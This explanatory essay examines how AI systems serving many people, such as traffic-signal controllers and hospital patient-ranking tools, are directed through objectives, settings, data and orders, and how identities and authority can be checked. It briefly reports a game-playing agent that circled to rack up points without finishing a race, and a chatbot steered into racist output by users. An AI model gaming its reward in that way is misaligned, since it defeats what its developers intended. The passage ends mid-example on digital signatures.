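# How AI systems with many users can verify whose commands to follow

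## What counts as a command to a system that optimises an objective?

Many AI systems act for large numbers of people, such as those that set a city's traffic signals or rank a hospital's patients by how urgently they need care. Engineers build such a system around an objective, a quantity that the system tries to maximise or minimise, and the system computes its actions from data. It rarely receives an order, meaning an explicit instruction to do or not do a particular thing. Verifying whose commands it should follow therefore requires first deciding what counts as a command to it. Established ways of checking who is giving an order help little if people direct the system mostly by other means.

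People usually picture one commander and one machine. Isaac Asimov gave the best-known version in his short story "Runaround" (1942), where the second of three laws requires a robot to obey human beings unless doing so would break the first law, which forbids harming humans. The second law doesn't specify which human beings, and Asimov returned to that gap in ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974). In that story, a manufacturer wants to bring its robots to Earth, where anyone might give them orders, and has to teach them to tell a responsible authority from a stranger giving orders on a whim. Two of the robots conclude that they are the persons best qualified to command.

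A signal controller fits this picture badly, partly because hardly anybody gives it instructions. A pedestrian pressing a button comes closest, but the *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older handbook from the US Federal Highway Administration, uses the term "call" for both a button press and a car stopping over a detector. A call is evidence that someone is waiting, and the controller may serve it much later. Patients have even less of a voice in a ranking tool, though they have the most at stake, because the tool receives data such as their blood pressure rather than requests from them. "Obey the user" could therefore mean obeying the driver, the engineer or the council in the first case, and the patient, the doctor or the hospital in the second. A more useful term is "principal", a person or body on whose behalf the system should act, since it allows for the many principals that both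 systems have.

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, argues that obedience, including Asimov's laws, is too narrow a frame for present AI, partly because these systems learn their behaviour from data and partly because many people and institutions share them. The point about sharing applies to both examples. Learning matters less than it seems, because the signal controller described next learns nothing and its calculations are simple enough to do on paper, yet "obey the user" still doesn't identify whom it should obey.

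### From data to a decision

Signal controllers come in several kinds. The simplest runs through fixed times. In Sydney, according to NRMA's *Could AI control traffic lights*, an article from an Australian motoring organisation, detectors in the road feed a central computer system that looks for the most efficient cycle of lights at each junction and across the network. A third kind, "max-pressure" control, is the easiest to follow from data to green light. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, set out its common form in three steps, which the controller repeats at every update:

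1. It gives each movement (a path from one road into another) a weight: the queue waiting to make that movement, minus the queues on the road ahead, each multiplied by the share of traffic that will join it.
2. It multiplies each weight by the rate at which vehicles can cross on green, then adds up the results for all movements that share a green. The sum is the "pressure" of that green.
3. It gives the next green to the set of movements with the highest pressure.

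Say 12 cars are waiting to go straight on. Beyond the junction, 60% of them will join a queue of 5 and the other 40% will turn into an empty road. The weight is 12 − (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0) = 9. The subtraction stops the controller from sending cars into a road that is already full. In the standard model, the method provably keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any control scheme could. That model assumes every road has unlimited room for its queue, which no real road has. The weight can use travel time or delay instead of queue length, and Al Asif and colleagues review many variants that differ in little else.

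None of these three steps takes an order as an input. A mayor or an ambulance driver can affect the result only by changing one of the quantities or by intervening from outside the calculation.

A tool that tells a hospital's doctors which ward patients to see next works similarly. It reads each patient's age, pulse, oxygen level and recent laboratory results from the record. A statistical model combines these into a single number, such as the estimated probability that the patient will need intensive care within a day. Developers fitted the model earlier, using records of past patients whose outcomes they knew. The tool sorts the patients by that number and alerts staff to anyone above a threshold. Doctors can depart from the list, so it binds them less than a red light binds a driver, but on a busy night it largely determines who waits.

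### Six routes by which people direct the system

| Route | Traffic signals | Patient ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Live order | A fire engine requests a green as it approaches | A senior nurse moves a patient to the top of the list |
| Objective and its weights | A council has the controller count people instead of vehicles | A hospital ranks by expected benefit from treatment instead of by risk |
| Constraints | Two conflicting movements never have green together | Every patient with chest pain gets a heart trace within ten minutes, whatever the score |
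| Settings and thresholds | An engineer caps the green at 40 seconds | A ward raises its alert threshold from 10% to 15% risk |
| Input data | A detector registers a waiting car | A nurse records a blood pressure |
| Training and updates | Developers train a controller to reduce people's delay | Developers refit the model on the hospital's own patients |

Traffic signals do receive live orders in the ordinary sense, each with a sender and a time of sending. Ohio DOT's *Roadway Signal Preemption Functional Area*, part of the state's specification for roadside equipment, requires signals to override what they were doing when an emergency vehicle requests it. Delaware Department of Transportation's *Preemption and Priority Control of Traffic Control Signals* allows a range of responses to approaching vehicles of certain classes, from extending a green that is already showing to replacing the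 entire set of phases.

Constraints and settings are easy to confuse. A constraint is a condition that an action must meet regardless of its effect on the objective. "No green shorter than the minimum" is a constraint, and the number of seconds is a setting. Engineers disagree about that number. FHWA gives 10 to 15 seconds as typical for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit above 40 miles per hour, but reports that some practitioners defend 15 seconds or more at certain junctions while others go as low as 2. Identical equipment will therefore treat a side street quite differently from one town to the next, depending on the number someone entered. The maximum green is also a setting. It limits how long everyone else waits and protects the junction against a broken detector that keeps reporting a car.

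Control can move from one route to another. In South Australia the green signal for pedestrians typically lasts a fixed five seconds. South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *Smart technology trial to save commuters time and money* describes a detection system that will count the people waiting and lengthen the signal accordingly. An engineer's number gives way to a camera's count, and whoever maintains the camera now has some of the influence that the engineer had. (Somebody who feeds the camera a false picture has it too, which is a separate problem.)

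Training is the hardest route to see afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. *HumanLight* (2023), a paper on using this method to control traffic signals, reviews controllers whose reward counts travellers rather than vehicles. An engineer can read a weight directly from the max-pressure formula, but once training has ended, the choice of reward is visible only in the controller's behaviour.

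The routes also differ in how long their effects last. A fire engine's request affects one junction for about a minute. A change to a controller's objective affects every decision it makes until somebody changes it back, which is 8,640 decisions a day if the controller updates every ten seconds.

### A bus, twelve cars and no order

Suppose the next green light can go to road A, where 12 cars wait, or to road B, where 5 cars and a bus carrying 30 passengers wait. The roads ahead are clear, and vehicles cross at the same rate from both. A controller that counts vehicles gives the green light to road A, by 12 to 6. An engineer then changes the objective so that the controller counts people, at 1.5 per car. Road A scores 12 × 1.5 = 18 and road B scores 5 × 1.5 + 30 = 37.5, so road B gets the green light. Without anyone giving an order, the change has produced the same result as a dispatcher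 radioing "let the bus through".

Ahmed, Liu and Gayah (2024), in *OCC-MP*, designed a max-pressure controller of this sort and tested it in simulation. They object that the original rule can favour five cars, each carrying one person, over a bus carrying fifty. Their version multiplies the difference between the queues behind and ahead by the average number of people per waiting vehicle. When nothing is waiting ahead, the result is the number of people in the queue.

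When the facts change, the new objective can give a different result from the dispatcher's order. If the bus is empty, B scores 7.5 and A wins. If five vehicles already stand on the road beyond B, the difference in queues falls to 1 and the average occupancy is 6.25, so B scores 6.25 and A wins again. An order would have moved the bus in both cases. Ahmed and colleagues count this against orders, because older priority schemes give an empty bus the green over a long queue of cars, which may then back up through the previous junction. Their objection seems right for buses, but less obviously so for a fire engine, whose request is meant to hold however many people are waiting on the other road.

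Changing a small assumption can also have the same effect as an order. If the bus carries 10 passengers instead of 30, and each car carries 1.5 people, A wins by 18 to 17.5. *A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues* (2024) uses 1.3 people per vehicle to add up travellers' delays, and with that figure B wins by 16.5 to 15.6. The paper also includes pedestrians in the controller's calculation. If the bus has 30 passengers again, each car has 1.5 people, and 20 pedestrians are waiting to cross on A's green, counting them equally with everyone else makes A win by 38 to 37.5. Those pedestrians may have been there before the controller counted them. A technician who changes a decimal in a configuration file, or adds a category to the count, can therefore give the other road the green without any order appearing in the log.

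Councils already face this choice. City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026) announced a trial at a junction north of Brisbane, using equipment that can prioritise certain types of road user, such as buses and cyclists. In *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, Mirjalili (2026) discusses the trial, imagines a school crossing at half past eight with cars, a full bus, a cyclist and children on foot, and argues that the hard part is deciding whose time matters most. A city that buys the equipment and accepts the supplier's default weights has answered that question without noticing.

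The same thing happens on a hospital ward. Suppose one patient has a 30% risk of dying within a day, which treatment can lower only to 28%, and another has a 12% risk, which prompt treatment lowers to 3%. A tool that ranks patients by risk sends the doctor to the first, while one that ranks them by the benefit of treatment sends the doctor to the second, whose risk would fall by nine percentage points rather than two. The hospital may have good reasons for either ranking, and whoever chooses between them decides which patient the doctor sees first.

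### Instructions, intentions and values

If choosing an objective is a way of commanding a system, it matters how much of what a person wants the objective can capture. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow. The system could do what a person tells it to do (instructions), what the person meant (intentions), what the person's behaviour shows they prefer (revealed preferences), what they would prefer if they were rational and informed (informed preferences), what is objectively good for them (interests), or what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that (values).

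What developers instruct a system to do can differ from what they intend, even in a game. Gabriel cites a program that developers trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It got a high score by going round in circles and never finished the race.

"Minimise the number of waiting vehicles" is an instruction in this sense. The engineer who wrote it probably intended to get people across town, and residents may think children's safety outside a school matters more than either. The controller has only the count to work with. Gabriel deals mostly with one person and one machine. In a city, the bus company and the drivers on road A intend different things, so there is no single intention behind the instruction. Gabriel also asks who has the right to select the values, and on what basis.

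This limits what verification can establish. Proof that the city's chief engineer set the objective shows that the instruction is genuine. It doesn't show that the objective captures what the engineer meant, that the city agrees with it, or that it is better than one an impostor might set.

### Four questions to ask of a command

Gabriel points out that Asimov's laws require robots to obey orders only when doing so doesn't violate the ban on harming people, so even with one commander, a genuine order could fail a test. With many possible commanders there are more tests, and people often confuse them.

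At three in the morning, someone uses a surgeon's account to tell a hospital's ranking tool to put the patient in bed 14 at the top of the scan list.

Authentication means checking that a message or session comes from the person or device named as its source. A command sent from the surgeon's account may come from the surgeon, who tapped a badge and typed a PIN, or from a colleague who found the screen unlocked.

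Authorisation is deciding whether an authenticated party may do a particular thing. The software looks up the surgeon's role in a table of permissions and finds that surgeons may reorder the scan list.

Authority is the right, given by law, office or consent, to direct the system in a given matter. Suppose the surgeon moved to another hospital on Monday and nobody has updated the permissions table. The surgeon's message is authentic and the software authorises it, but the surgeon no longer has authority over bed 14. Meanwhile, the doctor who took over on Monday has full authority but can't log in.

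*Is it wise?* An order may be unwise even if the surgeon is the right person and has both the permission and the authority to give it. The surgeon may not know that the patient has a pacemaker that the scanner could damage, or the change may push a patient with a suspected stroke down the list.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. FireRescue1's *Va. city rolls out green-light technology for fire trucks, not ambulances* (2026) reports on a Virginia city whose new system gives fire trucks priority at junctions but excludes ambulances, over the objections of emergency medical officials. An ambulance crew there could prove which vehicle they were driving and still have to wait at a red light. A better transmitter wouldn't settle the dispute, which is over authorisation.

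Software can quickly check a login and a table of permissions. But authority depends on rosters, contracts and statutes, and the table reflects these only as far as somebody keeps it up to date.

The same questions apply to the analyst who raises the alert threshold and the supplier who sends out a refitted model. Their changes affect far more patients than the surgeon's message does, and a hospital that checks identity only when someone reorders the list leaves these changes unchecked. The questions suit input data less well. A pulse reading can move a patient up or down the list, just as a nurse can, but it comes from a monitor, and it makes no sense to ask whether a monitor has the right to report a pulse. Staff need to know whether the reading came from the device on that patient's finger and whether it is accurate.

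## Who directs a traffic network or a diagnostic system, and can their aims be combined?

A driver waiting at a red light is one of the signal controller's principals, because the city runs its signals partly for drivers. But the driver can direct the controller only by arriving where a detector will register the car. The company that sold the controller is in the opposite position. The city doesn't run its signals for the company's benefit, yet a software update from the company can change every green in the network. The people whom a system should serve are therefore not always the people who can steer it. The main parties, what they usually want and the routes they control are roughly these:

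| System | Party | Usually wants | Routes it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Road agency | Shorter journeys and fewer deaths across the city | Objective and its weights, constraints |
| Traffic | Signal engineer | Junctions that behave predictably | Settings and thresholds, live orders from the control room |
| Traffic | Vendor | Sales, and one product that suits every city | Training and updates, default weights |
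| Traffic | Bus operator | Buses on time | Live orders (priority requests), input data such as passenger counts |
| Traffic | Emergency services | An immediate green | Live orders |
| Traffic | Drivers | Short waits | Input data |
| Traffic | Pedestrians | Short waits and safe crossings | Input data, through a button or a camera |
| Medicine | Patient | Good care, soon | Input data |
| Medicine | Clinician | The best for the patients in front of them | Live orders, input data |
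| Medicine | Hospital | Good outcomes within a budget | Choice of objective, settings and thresholds, constraints |
| Medicine | Insurer | Lower costs | Input data (claims records), and the objective indirectly, through what it pays for |
| Medicine | Developer | Sales and accurate predictions | Training and updates, objective |
| Medicine | Regulator | Products that don't harm patients | Constraints |

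In practice, the road agency and the signal engineer may be the same person in a small town, and a patient can refuse a scan, which overrides the ranking for that patient only. Still, the drivers, pedestrians and patients who live with the results control little except input data. One person's data hardly affects the system, and few people who supply data think of themselves as directing it.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that this imbalance is central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions or values. A system can only be aligned relative to particular principals, so the question is whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". LaCroix uses the principal-agent problem from economics, where a principal delegates work to an agent, to describe failures along three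 axes. The objective may miss what the principal wants, the principal may be unable to see what the agent is doing, or the system may serve some principals at the expense of others. Fixing one failure doesn't fix the others. For example, a traffic controller that counts vehicles might match a road agency's aim exactly and leave every calculation open to inspection, yet still be badly aligned for pedestrians.

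LaCroix also divides principals into shareholders, who create, deploy, use or profit from a system, and stakeholders, whom it affects. LaCroix argues that the worst failures occur when the two groups are distinct. The division is a little coarse for traffic, since it counts regulators, end users and the vendor all as shareholders, and a driver belongs to both groups. LaCroix's "scaling hypothesis" is that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread more widely and affect more kinds of people. LaCroix's example of an easy case is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because its task is narrow and few people are directly involved. A signal controller also has a narrow task, but a whole city has a stake in it, which suggests that having many principals makes alignment harder even when the system is simple.

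### Providers and deployers in European law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides most responsibility between two roles, providers and deployers. According to Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system "under its authority" for non-personal purposes. The signal vendor and the medical developer are therefore providers, while the road agency and the hospital are deployers. A city that builds and runs its own controller is both a provider and a deployer.

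The Act's heavier duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that providers must supply instructions for use and are responsible for the basic tools of human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the legal text on deployers, who must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where deployers control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. They must also tell people if a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

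Under Article 26, patients are informed but have no say in the objective. The requirement that overseers have "authority" includes no method for a system to recognise who has it.

A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and, at least on paper, take over responsibility for it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to help when that happens by handing over documentation, explaining known failures and giving technical access for testing.

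None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amending regulation postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. Annex III, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The 2028 date generally applies to diagnostic tools that are medical devices and need an outside assessment. Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that installs a controller this winter could therefore have more than three years before the duties apply to it.

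It isn't entirely settled whether signal controllers are high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, includes AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, and a controller that prioritises some road users over others. It leaves out software that analyses traffic without changing any signals. The examples accompany draft guidelines that the Commission published in May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The July amendment excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation and convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor could argue that its controller only saves time, especially if separate hardware prevents conflicting green lights. But the Commission points out that a malfunction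 could delay ambulances, which seems the better argument.

### A drug company behind the alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, sold software that US doctors used to keep patients' records. The software also showed doctors short prompts about treatment, called alerts, while they were seeing patients. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted that it had solicited and received kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer in return for using the software to influence prescriptions.

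The manufacturer's marketing department paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million for one alert about pain and helped design it. Both companies expected the alert to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, and Practice Fusion had promoted the deal as a good return on the manufacturer's investment. Practice Fusion agreed to pay over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered separate claims that the company had misrepresented what its software could do.

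The government also alleged, and Practice Fusion did not admit, that the company had thirteen other arrangements with drug companies, and that sponsors helped choose the medical guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for when a doctor would see one and, in some cases, write the text. The settlement resolved these claims without any finding of liability. If the claims are accurate, sponsors helped determine when alerts appeared and what some of them said without needing an account on a doctor's computer.

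Checking identities would not have exposed the arrangement. The alert came from Practice Fusion, which had every technical permission to publish it, and the prescription was written by a real doctor. The manufacturer directed the system without being one of its principals, by acting through a party that had passed every check. The Department of Justice agreement instead required an independent organisation to review and approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could introduce it, and required the company to publish documents about what it had done.

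The AI Act's roles of provider and deployer would have covered only part of this case. Practice Fusion resembles a provider and a clinic resembles a deployer, but a sponsor that pays for a change is neither. Alerts that follow fixed criteria written by people may not count as AI under the Act. The doctors faced what LaCroix calls an asymmetry of information, because nothing on the screen showed whether an alert reflected a medical judgement or a marketing one.

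### Predicting cost in place of need

A widely used US care-management tool went wrong without anyone needing to hide anything. Hospitals and insurers used it to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the tool's scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients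 cost roughly $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated their need.

In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score, the share of patients above the cut-off for help who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

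The developers chose to predict cost, which hospitals and insurers have obvious reasons to care about. But nobody seems to have knowingly chosen a programme that required Black patients to be sicker before it helped them. That requirement resulted from using cost as the training target. A hospital manager could have verified the identity of everybody involved and found the tool's cost predictions accurate, yet still missed the problem. Comparing the tool's scores with a measure of illness exposed it.

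For public health services, the European Commission classes a tool that evaluates whether someone is eligible for preventive screening as high-risk, while one that only identifies people who need preventive care generally falls outside that category. Software that automatically enrols the top 3% looks more like an eligibility tool, however it is marketed.

### The unstated cost of a missed emergency

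A language model's aim may not be written down, even as a training target. *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer health service from OpenAI on written descriptions of patients. In more than half of the clear emergencies, the service failed to send the patient to hospital, and it advised some patients with life-threatening conditions to see a doctor within a day or two.

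Such a failure could mean that the model didn't recognise the emergencies, or that it recognised them but required too much certainty before acting. To distinguish these explanations, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked a model how probable it was that the patient in each description needed emergency care. In a separate query they asked what the patient should do. From the pairs of answers they estimated how many times worse the model treated a missed emergency than an unnecessary trip to hospital.

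The link between the ratio and the decision is simple. A decision-maker who wants to minimise expected cost should refer a patient whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds

cost of an unnecessary referral ÷ (cost of an unnecessary referral + cost of a missed emergency).

If a missed emergency and an unnecessary hospital visit are equally bad, the threshold for sending a patient to hospital is a 50% chance that they need emergency care. If a missed emergency is five times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%. A patient with a 20% chance of needing emergency care stays at home under the first threshold and goes to hospital under the second, although the medical assessment is the same.

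The main analysis used 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of those emergencies and unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. Yamin and colleagues then tested GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, and models from two other developers. All of them ranked patients well, scoring between 0.95 and 0.99 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Without any instruction about costs, the models from the other two developers caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarm rates between 12% and 28%.

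When the researchers told GPT-5-mini in ordinary language that missing an emergency was five or ten times worse than an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Most of the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting shifted in the requested direction. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely when they reasoned before answering, the Claude models shifted less than requested, and some small models without reasoning barely changed. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could instead choose a ratio, review a modest number of its own cases and set the threshold outside the model. This works even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, as most were, provided it still ranks patients in the right order.

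The unstated costs may not fully explain the missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than a threshold on GPT-5-mini's own probabilities should have caught at the same rate of false alarms, so a different threshold can't explain the whole gap. The researchers had no access to the version of the service that failed, or to OpenAI's instructions for it. The 64 emergencies are also variations on only about four cases, because each description appeared in 16 versions that varied details such as race and sex. Results were similar in a larger set of 1,248 cases, 640 of them urgent on a broader definition, though the rankings were slightly weaker, from 0.88 to 0.94.

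Even so, each of the 18 configurations had a default ratio, and the defaults varied widely between models and between reasoning settings of one model. A clinic that turns on more reasoning to get better diagnoses may therefore also change how readily the system sends people to hospital. The definition of an AI system in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers "explicit or implicit objectives", and these ratios are a good example of implicit ones. Training decisions produced them, but it's quite possible that no one at the developer, the clinic or anywhere else chose them.

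Doctors have implicit priorities too. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 dilemmas to 25 US-based physicians and 12 language models. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options that favoured different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes or preventing harm. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The typical model gave the same answer in at least nine of ten attempts on 82% of the dilemmas, and how much its answers varied had almost no relation to how divided the physicians were.

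Most of the models' priorities fell within the range found among the physicians. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities may find another doctor, and a health service that gives every patient the same model removes that variety. Chandak and colleagues forced a choice between two options, and reviewers often disagreed about which values an option served, so the models' exact value profiles deserve less weight than the finding that models were consistent where physicians disagreed.

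### Adding up what the principals want

Once a city or hospital knows who its principals are, it could try to serve all of them by combining their aims into a single objective. The usual proposal is a weighted sum. Each principal *i* gives every plan a number, the utility *uᵢ*, and receives a weight *wᵢ*. The system picks the plan with the highest total:

*w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ*

The traffic controller that counts people instead of vehicles uses a simple weighted sum, with the same weight for every traveller. Weighted sums also have theoretical support. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society both make consistent choices under uncertainty, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and utilities have no natural common unit.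 Whoever sets the scale is therefore directing the system, because doubling all of one principal's numbers has the same effect as doubling that principal's weight.

LaCroix objects to aligning AI with "human values" because the set of preferences everyone shares shrinks to almost nothing as the number of people grows. That is a good argument against waiting for agreement, but a weighted sum doesn't need agreement. It lets a large gain for one person outweigh small losses for others, which some people will find unacceptable in medicine. A designer can instead maximise the utility of whoever does worst, treat certain demands as constraints rather than as part of the sum, or rank the principals so that one prevails in a conflict, as some developers of language models do. All of these methods still require the system to find out what each principal wants.

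### Two accounts or one exaggeration

Suppose a city asks a bus operator, a taxi firm and a delivery firm to compare a new signal plan, X, with the existing plan, Y. Their true values for having X instead of Y are +10, −4 and −4. With equal weights, the total is +2 and X wins. The taxi firm has two ways to reverse the result:

| What the city receives | Total for X over Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|
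| Honest reports: +10, −4, −4 | +2 | X |
| The taxi firm registers twice: +10, −4, −4, −4 | −2 | Y |
| The taxi firm registers once but reports −7: +10, −7, −4 | −1 | Y |

An identity check can stop the double registration if the city uses it to establish that no two accounts represent the same principal. An ordinary login would let both accounts through, since they may belong to real employees with valid passwords. It is harder to establish that the principals are different if the taxi firm is willing to set up a subsidiary.

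An identity check can't stop the exaggeration, because the −7 does come from the taxi firm, through its only account, from a person entitled to submit it. The city has no document or device to check the number against, because the true −4 is a fact about what the firm wants. Under this rule, overstating its dislike of X can never make the firm worse off, however the others report, so it may as well report the most extreme value the form allows. If the form allows values from −10 to +10 and everyone reasons this way, the city receives +10, −10 and −10, and Y wins. The sum is then just a majority vote and no longer reflects how strongly each party feels.

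In a majority vote between two plans, nobody gains by voting against their true preference, but here the vote picks Y although X does more good in total. Honest voting is harder to secure with three or more plans. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if a rule always picks a single winner, at least three outcomes can win, and people may rank them in any order, then either somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences or one person, called a dictator, always gets their way. For example, a voter may gain by abandoning a favourite who has no chance and voting for a tolerable second choice. The theorem doesn't show that manipulation is frequent or always easy.

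*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a machine serving several people could learn their preferences by watching what they do instead of asking them. In an ordinary assistance game, a machine tries to serve one human and learns what that person wants from their behaviour. Both benefit if it learns correctly. In the multi-principal version, several humans each demonstrate how they would do a task, and the machine then tries to maximise the sum of their utilities. Each human still wants the machine to maximise their own utility, so they have a reason to misrepresent their preferences in the demonstration.

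A later theorem by Gibbard, which covers rules that use chance, extends the difficulty to this setting. It shows that the only rules safe from manipulation are random mixtures of rules that allow just two possible outcomes and rules that let one person choose. Fickinger and colleagues also showed that, for a common family of learning methods, a human can quickly calculate the most effective misleading demonstration. In a small grid world with two humans, the second human's best demonstration differed from an honest one. The general trick is to exaggerate how much one likes or dislikes something, as the taxi firm did with its −7.

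Fickinger and colleagues compare this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to how extreme the messages were and partly to how many there were, and their own work deals mainly with extreme messages. The taxi firm's two tricks closely resemble these two causes.

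Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from behaviour that matters to the person for its own sake. A driver who wants to mislead the machine by taking a long detour, for example, must actually drive it. They use β for how much people care about the direct results of their demonstration compared with what the machine does afterwards. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, and β is greater than M, people never gain by lying. In the simplest case, where the demonstration is a single action, a lie loses the person at least β points and gains them at most M from what the machine does afterwards. A smaller β can also reduce manipulation. In a vote among three options by three people, a third of the possible preferences gave a voter reason to manipulate when the demonstration had no consequences, compared with a ninth when β was 1.

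Inferring people's aims from their behaviour works best where they already do the activity themselves, as drivers do. It is less useful for patients, who can't demonstrate how they would run a hospital queue. Honest behaviour can also mislead. The low medical spending of Black patients in the care-management records was genuine and had real consequences for them, but it misrepresented their needs because it depended on the care available to them.

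Another way to discourage lying is to charge anyone whose report changes the result for the net loss this causes everyone else, a scheme that economists associate with Edward Clarke. If the taxi firm reports −7 and switches the result to Y, the bus operator loses 10 and the delivery firm gains 4, so the taxi firm pays 6. The plan it avoided would have cost it only 4, so it does better to tell the truth.

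But the charge works only if the city knows which accounts belong to the same participant. Suppose the taxi firm registers twice and reports −7 from both accounts. The total is 10 − 7 − 7 − 4 = −8, and Y wins. If the city removes either account to see whether it made the difference, the total is still −1 and Y still wins, so neither account pays anything. An identity check would have prevented the double registration, and the charge would have prevented the exaggeration from a single account, so a city that wanted honest reports would need both. A hospital can rarely use the charge, since it would mean asking patients to pay for moving others down the list.

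## How can a system check who is giving an order, and how strong must the check be?

A login shows only that whoever is typing holds an account's password or key, so it would not have exposed the taxi firm that registered twice. A system with many principals therefore needs one check when people enrol and another each time they return. It needs a third if it lets another organisation vouch for them.

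NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, grade these checks separately. Federal agencies must follow the guidelines, whose number is SP 800-63-4, and anyone else may. Each check has three assurance levels, which measure how strongly it ties an identity to a person:

| Level | Enrolment (IAL) | Login (AAL) | Identity passed on by another organisation (FAL) |
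|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation checks basic details against credible records | One factor, such as a password | A signed statement, which may be addressed to several services |
| 2 | It also collects more evidence and checks more rigorously that the applicant owns it | Two different factors, with a phishing-resistant option | A signed statement for one service only, which must start the exchange itself |
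| 3 | A trained agent also deals directly with the applicant at a supervised site and records a biometric, such as a fingerprint | Two factors, including a key that can't leave its hardware; phishing resistance is compulsory | The user must also prove directly to the service that they hold a key or similar device |

When a hospital enrols a doctor under these guidelines, it first collects enough evidence to single out one person. It then checks that the documents are genuine and belong to the applicant. It opens an account and attaches a card, phone or key to it only after those checks. The first step can reveal that one person has two accounts, but not that one taxi firm has enrolled two employees, because the guidelines cover only individual people, not organisations.

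The levels for logging in differ mostly in which attacks they stop. A fake login page can ask a doctor for a six-digit code and pass it to the real site within seconds, so the authentication volume of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* doesn't count typed codes as phishing-resistant. A security key avoids this by tying its response to the address of the site that requested it, so a response given to the fake site won't work on the real one. NIST allows biometrics only alongside a physical device, partly because faces and fingerprints aren't secret. It bans voice comparison altogether, so a control room that recognises a dispatcher by voice over the radio wouldn't meet any of the levels.

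A hospital may also let a regional health service check the login and send a signed statement that the user is Dr Khan. NIST calls this arrangement federation. Because the hospital depends on a check it didn't see, the federation volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* requires the sender to disclose the enrolment and login levels behind each statement, or to make no claim about them.

### How a signature ties an order to a key

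Level 3 logins, signed statements and vehicle certificates all rely on digital signatures. The sender keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The sender's software reduces the order to a number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the order, and combines the hash with the private key to make a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the order.

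The RSA method works the same way with numbers small enough to calculate with by hand. For example, the public key could be 33 and 3, the private key could be 7, and the command "green for northbound at junction 14" could have the hash 5.

- **Signing:** 5⁷ is 78,125, which leaves 14 when divided by 33. The signature is 14.
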